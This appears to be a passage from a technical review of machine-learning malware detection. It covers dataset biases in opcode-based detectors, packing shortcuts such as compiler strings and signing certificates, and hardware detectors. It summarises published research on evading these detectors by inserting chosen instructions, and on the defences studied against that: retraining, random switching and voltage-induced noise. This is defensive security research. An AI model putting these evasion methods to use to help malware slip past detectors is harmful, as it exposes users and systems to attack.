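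Models trained on Group B worked better on the other group's files. One trained on the 77,349 Group B test files scored 84.4% on Group A, and training on the 400,000 Group B training files instead raised the score only to about 87%. Raff and colleagues warn against merging the two groups and cross-validating on the mixture, because every fold would then contain the same biases. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017), which uses the same collections, cautions that the way the company gathered Group B may also have biased it.

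### From bytes to opcodes

A detector that uses opcode histograms could still learn to recognize code from Microsoft's compilers and libraries, even though a histogram contains no text in which the company's name could appear. Zak, Raff and Nicholas used the same collections to study what n-gram models learn from code, and trained all their models on Group B.

Zak and colleagues first divided each file into its header, data, list of imported functions and code, and trained a byte 6-gram model on each part. The code model reached 88.1% accuracy on Group B and 80.5% on Group A, so a byte n-gram model can learn something from code. But combining the four models gave no consistent gain over the best of them, and every combination did worse than a single model trained on whole files. Zak and colleagues infer that the models made similar mistakes, and that the code n-grams largely captured information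 already present in the header and imports.

They then disassembled the code and trained models on the instructions. The next table includes the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one (50% for guessing).

| Features | AUC, Group B | AUC, Group A | Recall, Open Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte 6-grams, whole file | 97.9% | 98.4% | 81.2% |
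| Byte 6-grams, code only | 95.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |
| Single opcodes | 70.3% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Opcode pairs | 85.4% | 38.4% | 26.5% |
| Opcode triples | 88.6% | 40.6% | 28.7% |
| Single opcodes, encodings separate | 84.5% | 69.4% | 46.1% |
| Opcode pairs, encodings separate | 89.9% | 72.9% | 43.8% |

Opcode pairs and triples did reasonably well on the company's files but failed on the others. Longer sequences did not help, and recall on Open Malware was only 19.2% with sequences of six opcodes. An AUC of 33% means that malicious files usually scored as more benign than the Windows files. This is worse than the complete failure to generalise that Zak and colleagues describe, because a model that had learned nothing relevant would score near 50%. Some of the opcode differences that marked malware in Group B therefore seem to have marked benign files in Group A. This would be expected if the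 detector relied on how the files were built or collected, although the experiment does not identify the cause.

Counting each encoding of an instruction separately raised the AUC on Group A by 36 points for single opcodes and 35 for pairs, but these models still performed much worse than those using byte n-grams from the same code. Disassembly may account for part of the gap, because the researchers had to drop the files their disassembler could not process, and some of the remaining files may contain errors.

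The experiment did not include the reverse test of training an opcode model on Windows files and trying it on Group B, so it is plausible but unproven that Microsoft's files explain the good results of earlier opcode studies. Zak and colleagues support this explanation by noting that they found no earlier malware detector in the literature that combined static instruction features with a company's production data.

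*EMBER* (2018), which introduced a public dataset, raises similar doubts about PE-Miner, a detector trained on 1,447 benign operating-system files and about 16,000 malicious ones. *Mal2GCN* (2021) addresses the problem by adding programs from software download sites to the files of several Windows versions. This is an improvement in principle, but the freeware in Group A shows that a small addition may change very little. Karbab's 2026 detector, which uses a language model to compare functions and has a reported F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96%, still takes its benign baseline from clean Windows installations.

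## A 2026 experiment with packed and unpacked programs

A packer hides the opcodes that a compiler produced. It compresses or encrypts the program and attaches an unpacking routine. When the packed file runs, this routine restores the original code in memory and jumps to it. More elaborate packers work in several layers, and some restore only a fragment of the program at a time, so the whole program is never in memory at once.

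A static detector reads a packed file before the program unpacks itself, so the opcode counts mostly reflect the unpacking routine. Unrelated programs can therefore have similar histograms if they share a packer, and packing can greatly change a program's histogram.

*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) used random forests with many kinds of static features to separate benign files from malware of 670 families. Opcode n-grams made up 23% of the total feature importance for unpacked files but only 8% for packed ones. Byte n-grams rose from 49% to 62%, probably because they can also match headers and other data that the packer leaves readable. Packing did not reduce accuracy, since the correlation between a family's share of packed files and the forest's accuracy on that family was only 0.015. The forests evidently relied on other cues, which are the subject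 of the experiments that follow.

### The data and findings from 2020

Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, asked whether a static detector can learn anything about packed programs beyond the fact that they are packed. They collected Windows programs that circulated in 2017 from a security company and the public EMBER dataset. They identified the packed ones by running each program and watching for code that it wrote into memory and then executed. They also searched the files for traces of known packers.

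The finished collection had 4,396 unpacked benign files, 12,647 packed benign files and 33,681 packed malicious files. It had no unpacked malware. The tools had found no packing in 5,752 malicious files, but the researchers inspected 20 of these by hand and found unpacking code in 18. They discarded the whole group, which they did not need for their own experiments.

One experiment used a random forest trained on equal numbers of unpacked benign and packed malicious files. On new files of the same two kinds, it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the benign files and missed 3.8% of the malware. It wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed benign files, about nine times the rate for unpacked ones. A forest that relied on packing alone would have flagged nearly all of them, so this one must have used other cues as well.

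The researchers then packed the files with nine commercial or free packers so they could control which ones each class used. When the benign training files included no packed ones, the forest flagged 99.8% of packed benign test files as malware. Adding packed benign files to the training set eventually reduced this to 16.0%. In another test, the researchers used four packers only on benign training files and the other five only on malware. When they swapped the packers for the test files, accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the forest had learned to recognise the packers.

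Further tests used one packer at a time for both classes, so that the choice of packer could not reveal the label. With opcode n-grams as the only features, accuracy depended on the packer:

| Packer | Accuracy with opcode n-grams alone |
|---|---|
| Petite, PELock, MPRESS | 88–89% |
| kkrunchy, UPX | 77% |
| PECompact | 66% |
| Obsidium, tElock, Themida | about 50% |

Packing therefore doesn't always remove the information in opcode counts. Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that packers preserve some information about the original file, but that this information doesn't necessarily concern the program's behaviour. They don't identify what the opcode features captured. A random forest trained on some packers also didn't reliably classify files from others. When the researchers left one packer out of the training set, the false positive rate on benign files from that packer ranged from 5%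 to 83%.

Commercial products had similar trouble in 2019, when six detectors that used machine learning on static features flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign files that the researchers had packed. This also matters for research because many studies take their labels from such products.

Later work found the same weakness in other kinds of detector. Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification*, tested newer models with a dataset that does include unpacked malware. They also found that detectors trained without packed benign files treat packing as a sign of malware. Kalapala and Zhang (2026), in *Packing Induced Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, studied a neural network that treats each file as an image. Adding packed benign files to the training data helped at first, but the results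 then became unstable, and the network failed on packers missing from that data.

### Six mixtures and an imitation tree

These experiments show that detectors make mistakes when packing is associated with malware. In May 2026, Mohammed and Zhang used the 2020 collection to examine which features a detector relies on, and how that changes as the association weakens. They made six mixtures of about 8,792 files each. Half of each mixture was packed malware, and the other half was benign files, which ranged from all unpacked to all packed across the six mixtures.

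The last column of this table, calculated from the counts, gives the accuracy of a rule that flags every packed file and no others.

| Mixture | Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Packed malware | Accuracy of flagging all packed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,396 | 0 | 4,396 | 100% |
| 2 | 3,517 | 879 | 4,396 | 90% |
| 3 | 2,637 | 1,758 | 4,396 | 80% |
| 4 | 1,758 | 2,637 | 4,396 | 70% |
| 5 | 879 | 3,517 | 4,396 | 60% |
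| 6 | 0 | 4,396 | 4,396 | 50% |

For each mixture, Mohammed and Zhang drew five datasets with as little overlap as possible and trained a TabNet classifier on each. TabNet is a neural network for tabular data, and it could select from over 56,000 features, including opcode n-grams, byte n-grams, printable text strings, imported functions and header fields. Accuracy was above 90% in every run.

The features a neural network uses cannot be read from it directly, so the experiment used TRUSTEE, a method that *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced for models of network traffic. TRUSTEE fits a decision tree that imitates the classifier. It replaces the true labels in the training data with the classifier's predictions and fits a tree to a sample. It then finds files on which the tree and the classifier disagree, adds them to the data with the classifier's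 predictions as labels, and fits another tree. After 20 rounds in this experiment, it kept the tree with the highest fidelity (agreement with the classifier) and pruned it to its most heavily used branches. It ran the whole procedure ten times and chose the tree that agreed best with the other nine.

Each feature in the tree then gets an importance score, and the scores in a tree add up to 1. These scores describe the tree, so they are informative about the classifier only if the fidelity is high. Mohammed and Zhang report no fidelity figures. Jacobs and colleagues also warn that the tree is generally not enough to diagnose a shortcut, and that an expert must check what the features mean. Mohammed and Zhang did this by locating the leading features in the files and examining the surrounding bytes.

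### Four instructions that read as text

In the first mixture, the feature with the highest importance in four of the five runs was the text string "QQSV", at between 0.43 and 0.53. The string is machine code. Each letter has the same byte value as a one-byte instruction that pushes a register onto the stack (a region of memory for temporary storage). Q pushes ecx, S pushes ebx and V pushes esi. A program that searches files for printable text doesn't distinguish instructions from text, so it reports these four bytes as a string.

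Runs of pushes like this are common at the start of a function, where the code saves registers and reserves space for variables. Mohammed and Zhang found the sequence in the code sections of unpacked programs that also carried a type of header associated with Microsoft's compiler, and concluded that the compiler had produced it. This is plausible, given how much compilers affect opcode counts, but they report no comparison with programs from other compilers.

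QQSV appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign files, or 69%. In the four runs that it led, it appeared in 339 to 373 of the 4,396 packed malicious files, or about 8%. (Elsewhere in the paper, Mohammed and Zhang give at least 3,350 for the benign files. In the run with the lowest total, 3,357 files across both classes contained QQSV, so the higher figure probably includes the malware.) In the run with 339, a rule that flags every file without QQSV would correctly classify the 3,018 benign files that contain it and the 4,057 malicious files that don't, or 80% of all the files, even though any harmless or malicious function might contain those four bytes.

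Many of the malicious programs may have contained the same sequence before packing hid it, so the low rate in malware doesn't mean that malware writers avoid Microsoft's compiler. QQSV is a shortcut that could indicate an unpacked file, a particular compiler or both.

The result appeared in four of the five runs, but the runs were not independent. The first mixture needs all 4,396 unpacked benign files in the collection, so every run used the same benign half and only the malware changed. If QQSV is unusually common in these particular files, that would affect all five runs.

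In the remaining run, the top feature was an opcode n-gram of alternating increment and add instructions. It appeared in 78% of the benign files and 14% of the malware, so on its own it separates the classes slightly better than QQSV does. The sequence is odd for compiled code. Some data, such as tables of addresses, can disassemble into something similar, so the feature may not represent real instructions.

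*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* lists a similar string, "QQQQS3", among the most useful for telling malware families apart, and describes it only as a short string. Read as machine code, it is five push instructions and the first byte of an exclusive-or instruction. Opcode patterns can evidently enter a detector through features not intended to represent opcodes, such as strings.

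### Certificates take over

QQSV was no longer a leading feature once the mixtures included packed benign files. In the second mixture, the leading features were short byte sequences from code-signing certificates, which are attached to a program's file and identify its publisher. Packing hides compiled code, but a packed file can still carry a readable certificate.

The next table shows how often some of the important features occurred in each kind of file. Each row comes from a single run.

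| Mixture | Feature | Importance | Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Packed malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | QQSV | 0.527 | 69% | – | 8% |
| 3 | Certificate bytes | 0.555 | 61% | 67% | 4% |
| 3 | Push, jump, push, push | 0.148 | 24% | 23% | 6% |
| 5 | Certificate bytes | 0.570 | 62% | 69% | 6% |
| 5 | Test, conditional jump, load address | 0.192 | 35% | 35% | 22% |

The difference in accuracy between the two cues explains much of the switch. Mohammed and Zhang don't report how many packed benign files contain QQSV. If the share is 8%, as in packed malware, flagging every file without QQSV would be right 80% of the time in the first mixture, 74% in the second and 68% in the third. Flagging every file without the certificate bytes would be right about 79% of the time in all three, assuming the rates from the third mixture apply throughout. A learner that uses the more accurate cue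 would therefore start with QQSV and change to certificates as soon as packed benign files appeared.

Certificate bytes were the most important feature in all five runs of the third mixture and four of the five runs of the fifth. In the fifth mixture's other run, a fragment of a web address ranked first. Certificate bytes still ranked first in the sixth mixture, where every file was packed and packing could no longer separate the classes. In the fifth mixture, opcode features were secondary but not negligible, although Mohammed and Zhang describe their contribution as marginal. An opcode n-gram had the second-highest importance in every run, scoring 0.13 to 0.19, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for the certificate and web-address features.

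The 2020 experiment produced a similar pattern with a random forest. When no benign training files were packed, 44 of the model's 50 most important features were byte n-grams and two were opcode n-grams. When a fifth of the benign files were packed, the top 50 included 48 byte n-grams and no opcode n-grams.

Unlike a shortcut created by accident during data collection, the link between certificates and benign files might remain even with better sampling, because legitimate companies may well sign their software more often than malware authors do. A certificate is still a poor substitute for evidence about behaviour. About a third of the benign files in these mixtures lacked the certificate bytes, and Aghakhani and colleagues point out that valid signatures have helped malware such as Stuxnet and Flame get past security products. Gibert and colleagues also found a model that relied on certificates,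 so the finding does not depend entirely on the 2020 collection.

### No unpacked malware

Mohammed and Zhang changed only the benign half of their mixtures. Every unpacked file in the mixtures was benign, so a detector could safely label any unpacked file benign. Adding packed benign files makes packing a less reliable sign of malware, but it doesn't stop a detector from assuming that unpacked files are benign.

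The lack of unpacked malware came from the original dataset. Aghakhani and colleagues had good reason to discard the 5,752 files, since most of those they checked were packed. But if two of the 20 checked really were unpacked, the discarded group contained several hundred unpacked malicious programs, though so small a sample gives only a rough estimate. Unpacked malware is uncommon, but nothing in these mixtures would train a detector to flag it, and tests on files from the same mixtures could not reveal the problem.

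Unpacked malware would also have helped to explain QQSV. If the sequence is a sign that a file is unpacked, it should be about as common in unpacked malware as in unpacked benign files. If it instead reflects a compiler that benign developers use more often, it should be rarer in the unpacked malware. The first mixture can't distinguish between these explanations because all its benign files are unpacked and all its malware is packed.

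The sixth mixture avoids this problem because every file in it is packed, so it can't show what the detector would learn about unpacked files.

### The second classifier and dataset

Mohammed and Zhang repeated the experiment with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to check that the results didn't depend on TabNet. For each of the five runs of the first mixture, their XGBoost table lists the same leading feature as their TabNet table, with the same importance to three decimal places. Two such different classifiers are very unlikely to produce five identical values, so this looks like a copying error. The published figures therefore provide no independent evidence that XGBoost relied on QQSV in the most biased mixture.

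For the other mixtures, the XGBoost values are new. QQSV still ranked first in one run of the second mixture. In another, the letters "oratio" ranked first. They occur in "Corporation" and resemble the fragments of Microsoft's name that Raff and colleagues found. Certificate bytes ranked first in every run from the third mixture onwards. This supports the view that the data, more than the type of classifier, determined which cues ranked first.

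A further test used XGBoost on the EMBER dataset, whose features do not include opcode n-grams. In each of three runs, a different feature dominated the imitation tree, with an importance of 1.00 in two runs and 0.77 in the third. Mohammed and Zhang infer that the classifier depended on a single strong cue. Another explanation is that TRUSTEE had pruned the trees so heavily that they no longer represented the classifier, whose accuracy was above 95%. A fidelity score would help decide between the two explanations.

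### Opcode features as behaviour

Mohammed and Zhang estimate that 85–90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. That estimate depends on how they classified the features. They counted opcode n-grams as behavioural because these come directly from executable code, but so does QQSV. They called QQSV a compiler artefact because they had looked at where it occurred, but they accepted opcode n-grams as a category. If the disassembler had listed QQSV's four instructions as four pushes, the same rule would have counted them as behavioural.

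The counts are another reason for doubt. Packing should hide opcode sequences in benign files as well as in malware, yet the two opcode n-grams in the table above were almost exactly as common in packed benign files as in unpacked ones, and much rarer in packed malware. These n-grams are not typical, because the tree chose them for separating the classes, but their counts suggest that many of the packed benign files still had plenty of ordinary code visible. Installers could be one reason, since they carry a compressed program inside a normally compiled one. Aghakhani and colleagues cite earlier work that counts the installer maker Inno as a packer.

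If benign developers and malware authors use different packers, a detector can use opcode n-grams to separate the classes by packer, without any information about what the hidden program does. Aghakhani and colleagues found some evidence of such a difference in this collection, where the malware had traces of 13 packers that they did not find in the benign files. They designed their second collection to control for this by using the same nine packers on both classes. Mohammed and Zhang did not use the second collection, so their opcode features may reflect packers as easily as behaviour.

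## A hardware detector based on executed instructions

Packing hides a program's original code from a static detector, but the processor must still execute that code, so a detector that counts executed instructions can include it in its counts. Tracing every instruction in software slows a program considerably. Researchers have therefore proposed hardware malware detectors, small classifiers in or beside the processor that evaluate each running program using low-level measurements.

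In *RHMD* (2017), Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues tested whether malware could escape such a detector by executing extra instructions that don't change its behaviour. As remedies, they then tried retraining the detector on altered malware and switching at random between several detectors.

### The data and the two models

Khasawneh and colleagues used 3,000 malicious Windows programs from the MalwareDB collection and 554 ordinary programs, including browsers, text editors, system programs and benchmarks that measure processor speed. They ran each program in a virtual machine and, after a warm-up period, recorded it until it had made 5,000 system calls or executed 15 million instructions. They used a software tool to record the programs, so the experiments simulated a hardware detector.

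Sixty percent of the programs went to training the detector, 20% to training an adversary's copy of it, and 20% to testing. The adversary had none of the detector's training programs, but had others from the same sources. Only about 111 of the test programs were benign, so each one misclassified as malware adds nearly a percentage point to the false positive rate.

The detector in the main experiments tracked the executed instructions whose frequency differed most between malware and ordinary programs in the training set. It resembles a detector version of Bilar's comparison, with dynamic counts instead of static ones. Selecting instructions by the size of the difference ignores its cause, so some of them may have been shortcuts. For example, a benchmark that repeats one calculation for minutes can have an unusual mix of instructions for reasons unrelated to its being harmless. Other detectors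 in the study used the distances between successive memory addresses, or processor events such as taken branches.

The detector classified each window of 10,000 executed instructions separately. A full recording contains up to 1,500 windows, and averaging the results over many of them compensates for mistakes on single windows. Because each window has a fixed length, every inserted instruction pushes another one out, so insertions dilute the other opcodes even if the detector uses raw counts.

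Khasawneh and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and a neural network. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the frequencies, adds a constant and converts the result to a probability, so it is a linear detector. The neural network had one hidden layer with as many units as features. Unlike logistic regression, it can separate the two classes with a curved boundary.

In a later study, *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021) trained a similar network on 3,000 malicious and 600 ordinary programs. With nobody trying to evade it, the network had a recall of 92.6% and a precision of 98%, and it wrongly flagged 7% of the ordinary programs. The precision is high largely because five-sixths of the programs were malicious. If only one in ten were malicious, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 60%.

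### Random and chosen insertions

The adversary in the 2017 study can observe the verdicts of a similar detector and wants the altered malware to keep most of its speed. The speed requirement matters because, as Khasawneh and colleagues acknowledge, no detector of this kind can catch malware that works arbitrarily slowly among harmless instructions. This requirement is reasonable for malware that sends spam or fakes clicks on advertisements, since its profits depend on how fast it runs.

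The detector was easy to copy. A neural-network copy of the logistic regression detector gave a different result from the original less than 1% of the time for each of the three kinds of feature. Copies of the neural network detector were somewhat less accurate.

As a control, Khasawneh and colleagues first inserted randomly chosen instructions into malware, adding one, two or three at each insertion point. None of these amounts helped the malware evade detection.

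They then used the copy to choose which instructions to insert. Against logistic regression, inserting one instruction at each insertion point let most of the malware evade detection and increased code size and running time by about 10% each. Against the neural network, about 80% of the malware evaded detection with two instructions per point.

The choice of instruction mattered so much because insertions pull a linear detector's weighted sum towards the average weight of the inserted instructions. A random selection mixes positive and negative weights, which partly cancel. In the invented example from the first section, adding ten C instructions was enough to evade the detector. Ten instructions divided equally among the three opcodes would lower the score only from 0.40 to about 0.24, and the detector would still flag the program.

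A neural network has no fixed weight for each instruction, so the researchers could only estimate which insertions would help. This is consistent with the network requiring more insertions.

The difference between random and chosen insertions shows that the detectors depended on particular instructions and were not confused by just any disturbance to the instruction mix. The random insertions, used as a control, stopped at a dose of three, while the chosen ones went up to 15, but the main results come from doses of one and two, where the comparison is fair.

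Evasion tests measure how easily someone can change the evidence a detector uses, so the experiment does not show that those instructions were shortcuts. An adversary can offset a frequency difference by inserting instructions, whether the difference comes from malicious behaviour or from a compiler. For example, a cryptocurrency miner executes many XOR instructions to mine, yet inserting other instructions would still reduce XOR's share of the total.

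### Retraining on altered malware

Once developers have samples of altered malware, they can train a learned detector on them, much as antivirus companies update their signatures when new malware appears. Khasawneh and colleagues tried this with training sets in which up to 25% of the malware was altered.

Logistic regression caught more of the altered malware as that share rose, but its recall on unmodified malware fell. It did not wrongly flag more ordinary programs. The researchers explain the drop in recall by saying that altered malware has crossed the straight boundary between the classes, and that there may be no other straight boundary with both kinds of malware on one side and ordinary programs on the other.

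Suppose that unmodified malware seldom executes a particular instruction, ordinary programs execute it moderately often, and altered malware executes it very often. A weighted sum can only rise or only fall as the instruction becomes more common, so this instruction alone cannot give both kinds of malware higher scores than ordinary programs. The detector must miss some of one kind unless other instructions help distinguish it from ordinary programs.

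The neural network could fit a curved boundary. With even a small share of altered malware in its training set, it detected such malware accurately and remained as accurate on unmodified malware and ordinary programs.

This success lasted only until the adversary responded. Khasawneh and colleagues copied the retrained network, altered the malware again to suit the new copy, added the results to the training set, and repeated the cycle. Each new network recognised the previous generation of altered malware but missed most of the current one. They had expected either that the network would eventually fail to separate the classes or that its boundary would become too tight to evade. After seven generations, the network could no longer separate malware from ordinary programs. (The paper calls this the second outcome, but it describes the first.)

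They offer two explanations. Instruction frequencies may not carry enough information, so that malware with enough inserted instructions can resemble ordinary programs in every frequency the detector measures. No model could then tell them apart using these features, although the overhead of the insertions grew with each generation and might become unacceptable to the adversary. Alternatively, the frequencies may still have carried enough information, but the small network could not represent such a complicated boundary, much as logistic regression had failed after one round. Repeating the seven rounds with a larger network would have helped to decide between these explanations.

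Retraining also works, at least at first, for detectors that measure hardware events instead of instruction frequencies. In Dhavlle, Shukla and colleagues' *HMD-Hardener*, an attack reduced a detector's accuracy from 82% to 18.1%, and training on altered samples brought it back to 81.2%. *Accurate and Robust Malware Detection* (2021) reports that robust training made a classifier based on decision trees up to 50 times less vulnerable to attack. These recoveries match the first round for Khasawneh's neural network, but they are little evidence that retraining would still work in a seventh round, after the adversary has had several chances to respond.

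### Switching between detectors at random

A fixed detector always gives the same verdict on the same measurements, which makes it easy to copy. Khasawneh and colleagues proposed keeping a pool of different detectors and choosing one at random for each verdict. The detectors differed in the features they measured and in the length of the window. Pools built from two or three kinds of feature had two or three detectors with one window length, and four or six with two.

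Copies became less accurate as the pool grew more varied. Malware altered using these copies could no longer evade detection effectively, and the larger and more varied pools detected it best.

Part of the improvement may have come from measuring more things rather than from choosing detectors at random. The researchers aimed their insertions at the instruction detector, but the pools also contained detectors that measured memory addresses or processor events. A fixed combination of the same detectors would have been a useful control, but the experiments do not include one. Khasawneh and colleagues reject fixed combinations because, they argue, an adversary can copy them.

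The theoretical argument about copying a detector uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which studies how many examples a learner needs to be fairly sure of finding a nearly correct rule. If a defender can learn a detector efficiently, an adversary who knows its features and type of model can learn it efficiently too. With enough observed verdicts, the adversary can bring the copy's error as close to zero as they like. A more complex detector may be harder to copy, but the same conclusion holds.

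Random switching gives the copy an error that more observations cannot remove. Suppose the defender uses two detectors equally often, and they disagree on a share d of programs. On the programs where they agree, a perfect copy makes no mistakes. Where they disagree, any single verdict is wrong half the time. The lowest possible error is therefore

copy's error = d / 2

For larger pools, Khasawneh and colleagues adapt an existing theorem that relates the copy's error to how often the detectors disagree. The theorem also shows that the lowest achievable error is at most twice the error rate of the least accurate detector in the pool.

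Their numerical example overstates the protection. They take two detectors with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, used equally often, and put the copy's unavoidable error between 0.15 and 0.4. Two such detectors can disagree on at most 0.3 of programs, if they never make the same mistake. If the weaker detector also makes all of the better one's mistakes, the two disagree on only 0.1. The copy's unavoidable error therefore lies between 0.05 and 0.15, so the lower end of their range is actually the defender's best case. In their experiments with six detectors, they measured an error of around 25%.

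This protection reduces accuracy. Detectors that are nearly always right nearly always agree, so switching between them is easy to copy. Strong protection requires detectors that disagree, and whenever two detectors disagree about a program, one of them is wrong. Khasawneh and colleagues therefore recommend simple, less accurate detectors that differ from one another. Because switching chooses each detector equally often, its accuracy is the average of the detectors' accuracies. If three detectors were right 95%, 90% and 85% of the time, switching would be right 90% of the time, five percentage points below the best detector.

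The theorem limits how closely a copy can match the pool, not how much malware gets through. Altered malware escapes reliably if every detector in the pool classifies it as harmless. The set of such programs shrinks as the detectors become more varied, but it need not disappear. Khasawneh and colleagues confirmed that an adversary who knows exactly which detectors are in the pool can still evade them all, though the altered malware runs much more slowly. They excluded this case from their threat model and suggested drawing the pool at random from a much larger set.

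### What switching costs in hardware

To estimate the hardware overhead, Khasawneh and colleagues added three detectors to an open-source processor design and implemented the modified design on a reconfigurable chip. The detectors increased the processor's area by 1.72% and its power use by 0.78%.

Islam and colleagues report much larger figures in 2021. Switching between two neural networks took 3.06 times as many lookup tables (the basic logic units of a reconfigurable chip) as a single unprotected network, and switching between four took 4.87 times as many. These figures don't conflict with the smaller ones, because they compare several detectors with one, while the smaller ones compare the detectors with an entire processor. Tripling the size of a very small component can still add little to the whole chip, although a designer short of space for the detector would care more about the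 comparison with a single detector.

The defender can select some detectors more often than others. Islam, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Hardware Malware Detectors That are Resilient to Adversarial Evasion*, chose the probabilities with a game-theory model in which the defender commits to them and the adversary responds. According to the summary in Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues' *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026), this method caught more than 45% of the unmodified malware and more than 30% of the altered malware that the original switching missed.

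The same 2022 work also presents a way to alter malware that adds over 60% less running-time overhead than one of the 2017 methods and over 80% less than the other. This weakens any defence that relies on evasion slowing the malware down, including the hope that the growing overhead would stop an adversary before the seventh round of retraining.

### Adding noise to a single detector

Random errors in the detector's arithmetic can also make its verdicts unpredictable, without the need to store several models. In the final version of *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh proposed causing these errors by running the detector at a lower voltage than the processor normally needs. This slows signals, so some calculations don't finish in time.

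In an experiment on a real Intel processor, lowering the voltage by roughly 0.10 to 0.15 volts caused occasional mistakes in multiplication but none in addition, subtraction or bitwise operations. The positions of the wrong bits varied from run to run, even when the numbers being multiplied stayed the same. The errors must be unpredictable because an adversary could learn a fixed pattern of errors like any other property of the detector.

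The detector was a neural network that classified programs by how often they executed different categories of instruction, such as arithmetic or control transfer. This is coarser information than a full opcode histogram. Islam and colleagues tested the detector's resistance to evasion in a simulation that added errors to its calculations, at a rate of 10% in the main tests. The errors reduced accuracy on unmodified programs by about two percentage points.

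The copies of the detector used three types of model. Some learned from the programs used to train the detector and others from a separate set. The last two columns show what share of the malware altered to fool a copy also escaped the detector.

| Type of copy | Training programs | Agreement, no noise | Agreement, noise | Escaped, no noise | Escaped, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Detector's own | 99% | 86% | 84% | 5.9% |
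| Neural network | Separate | 99% | 75.5% | 81.2% | 4.2% |
| Logistic regression | Detector's own | 92% | 76% | 72% | 9.7% |
| Logistic regression | Separate | 92% | 71% | 70.5% | 4.3% |
| Decision tree | Detector's own | 92% | 70% | 33% | 6.2% |
| Decision tree | Separate | 92% | 68% | 31.3% | 5.8% |

The improvement is large in every row. The paper's headline claim that the noisy detector catches more than 94% of altered malware holds in four of the six rows, and the lowest figure is about 90%. These results are for particular copies and a particular way of altering malware, so a different adversary might evade the detector more often.

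In a direct comparison, the noisy detector caught more than 53% of the altered malware that the most varied switching pool missed. Its accuracy on unmodified programs was up to two percentage points lower than the pool's, but it needed less memory and power because it stores only one model and runs at a lower voltage. Khasawneh worked on both defences, so a comparison by an independent group would be more persuasive.

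Using real voltage errors would be harder than simulating them. The right voltage varies from chip to chip and with temperature, so each device needs its own calibration and continual adjustment. The processor must restore the normal voltage before it does other work, and malware must not be able to control the setting. The lowest eight bits of multiplication results never changed in the hardware tests, so the method does not protect models that calculate with numbers very close to zero. In the 2021 version, the researchers found that lowering the voltage too far crashed the system. Even at low error rates, they could not tell whether a fault had occurred in memory or in a calculation.

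A fault's location can greatly affect how much it harms detection. In *Silent Blindness*, Zeraatkar, Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated faults, such as a decision permanently stuck at one value or a single wrong bit in a stored parameter, in 128 configurations of hardware detectors. They called a fault critical if it reduced recall by at least five percentage points. On average, 14.3% of faults in linear models and neural networks were critical, compared with 5.7% in decision trees. In one linear detector, changing a single bit reduced recall to zero.

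These faults persist, unlike the changing multiplication errors in *Stochastic-HMDs*, and the detectors measured hardware events. The results therefore don't contradict the claim that small random errors can help. But they suggest that lowering the voltage must not corrupt the detector's stored weights, because an error there would affect every later classification.

### Instruction frequencies and other hardware events

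Much of the later work on hardware detectors uses performance counters, registers that count events inside the processor. Typical events include cache misses (failed lookups in a small, fast memory) and wrongly predicted branches. A processor can usually count only a few kinds of event at once. Two programs with the same instruction frequencies can produce different event counts, for example because they access memory in a different order. Results for these detectors therefore may not apply to detectors that use opcode counts.

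The study by Zeraatkar and colleagues belongs to this group. It appeared online in August 2026 but is the accepted version of a 2024 conference paper. It compares 18 kinds of classifier on 3,700 malicious and 3,700 benign samples, using 70% of the samples for training and 30% for testing. The 16 features include the total number of executed instructions and the number of branches, but they don't include counts for individual opcodes.

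The table gives the accuracy of four of the classifiers with all 16 events and with subsets that a processor could count in a single run.

| Classifier | 16 events | 4 events | 2 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.4% | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Neural network | 82.3% | 79.0% | 76.6% |
| Decision tree (J48) | 96.6% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Random forest | 98.3% | 95.6% | 89.2% |

Zeraatkar and colleagues conclude that linear classifiers are unsuitable for this task. Khasawneh and colleagues had found a different weakness, that logistic regression cannot adapt to altered malware without losing recall elsewhere. Neither result shows that a random forest would withstand deliberately inserted instructions, since the 2026 study did not test evasion.

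Some of the events are coarse counts of particular kinds of instruction. The highest-ranked event in the study was the number of completed loads from memory, and branch counts also ranked highly. Inserting loads or branches would change these counts directly, but the effect on cache misses would depend on what the rest of the program was doing.

In *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, Kuruvila and colleagues (2020) applied random selection to these detectors too, by switching between classifiers that measured different sets of events. This improved accuracy on altered measurements by up to 31.5% and restored 99.4% of the original accuracy. They calculate that, in a system with 20 counters, the chance of an adversary guessing the exact combination of events and classifiers is about 10⁻¹⁸⁶⁴. But an adversary who can observe verdicts does not have to guess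 blindly, and altered malware can escape detection without an exact copy of the detector.

*Hydra* (Propp and Zahedi, 2026) divides each program's run into three parts and measures a different set of cache, branch and address-translation events in each, following a schedule drawn at random from probabilities learned in advance. Its accuracy was 97.1% and its false positive rate 3.1%, compared with 92.8% and 7.9% for the best detector with a fixed set of events. These results are for unmodified malware, and Propp and Zahedi leave resistance to adaptive evasion to future work.

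They avoided some common mistakes by training on older malware and testing on newer malware, keeping all samples of the same benchmark in one part of the data, and making 90% of the test samples benign. But the benign programs came almost entirely from benchmark suites, while the malware came from a public repository. A detector could therefore do well on these files partly by recognising benchmarks, and measuring more kinds of hardware event would not remove that shortcut.

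## Android detectors that read opcodes

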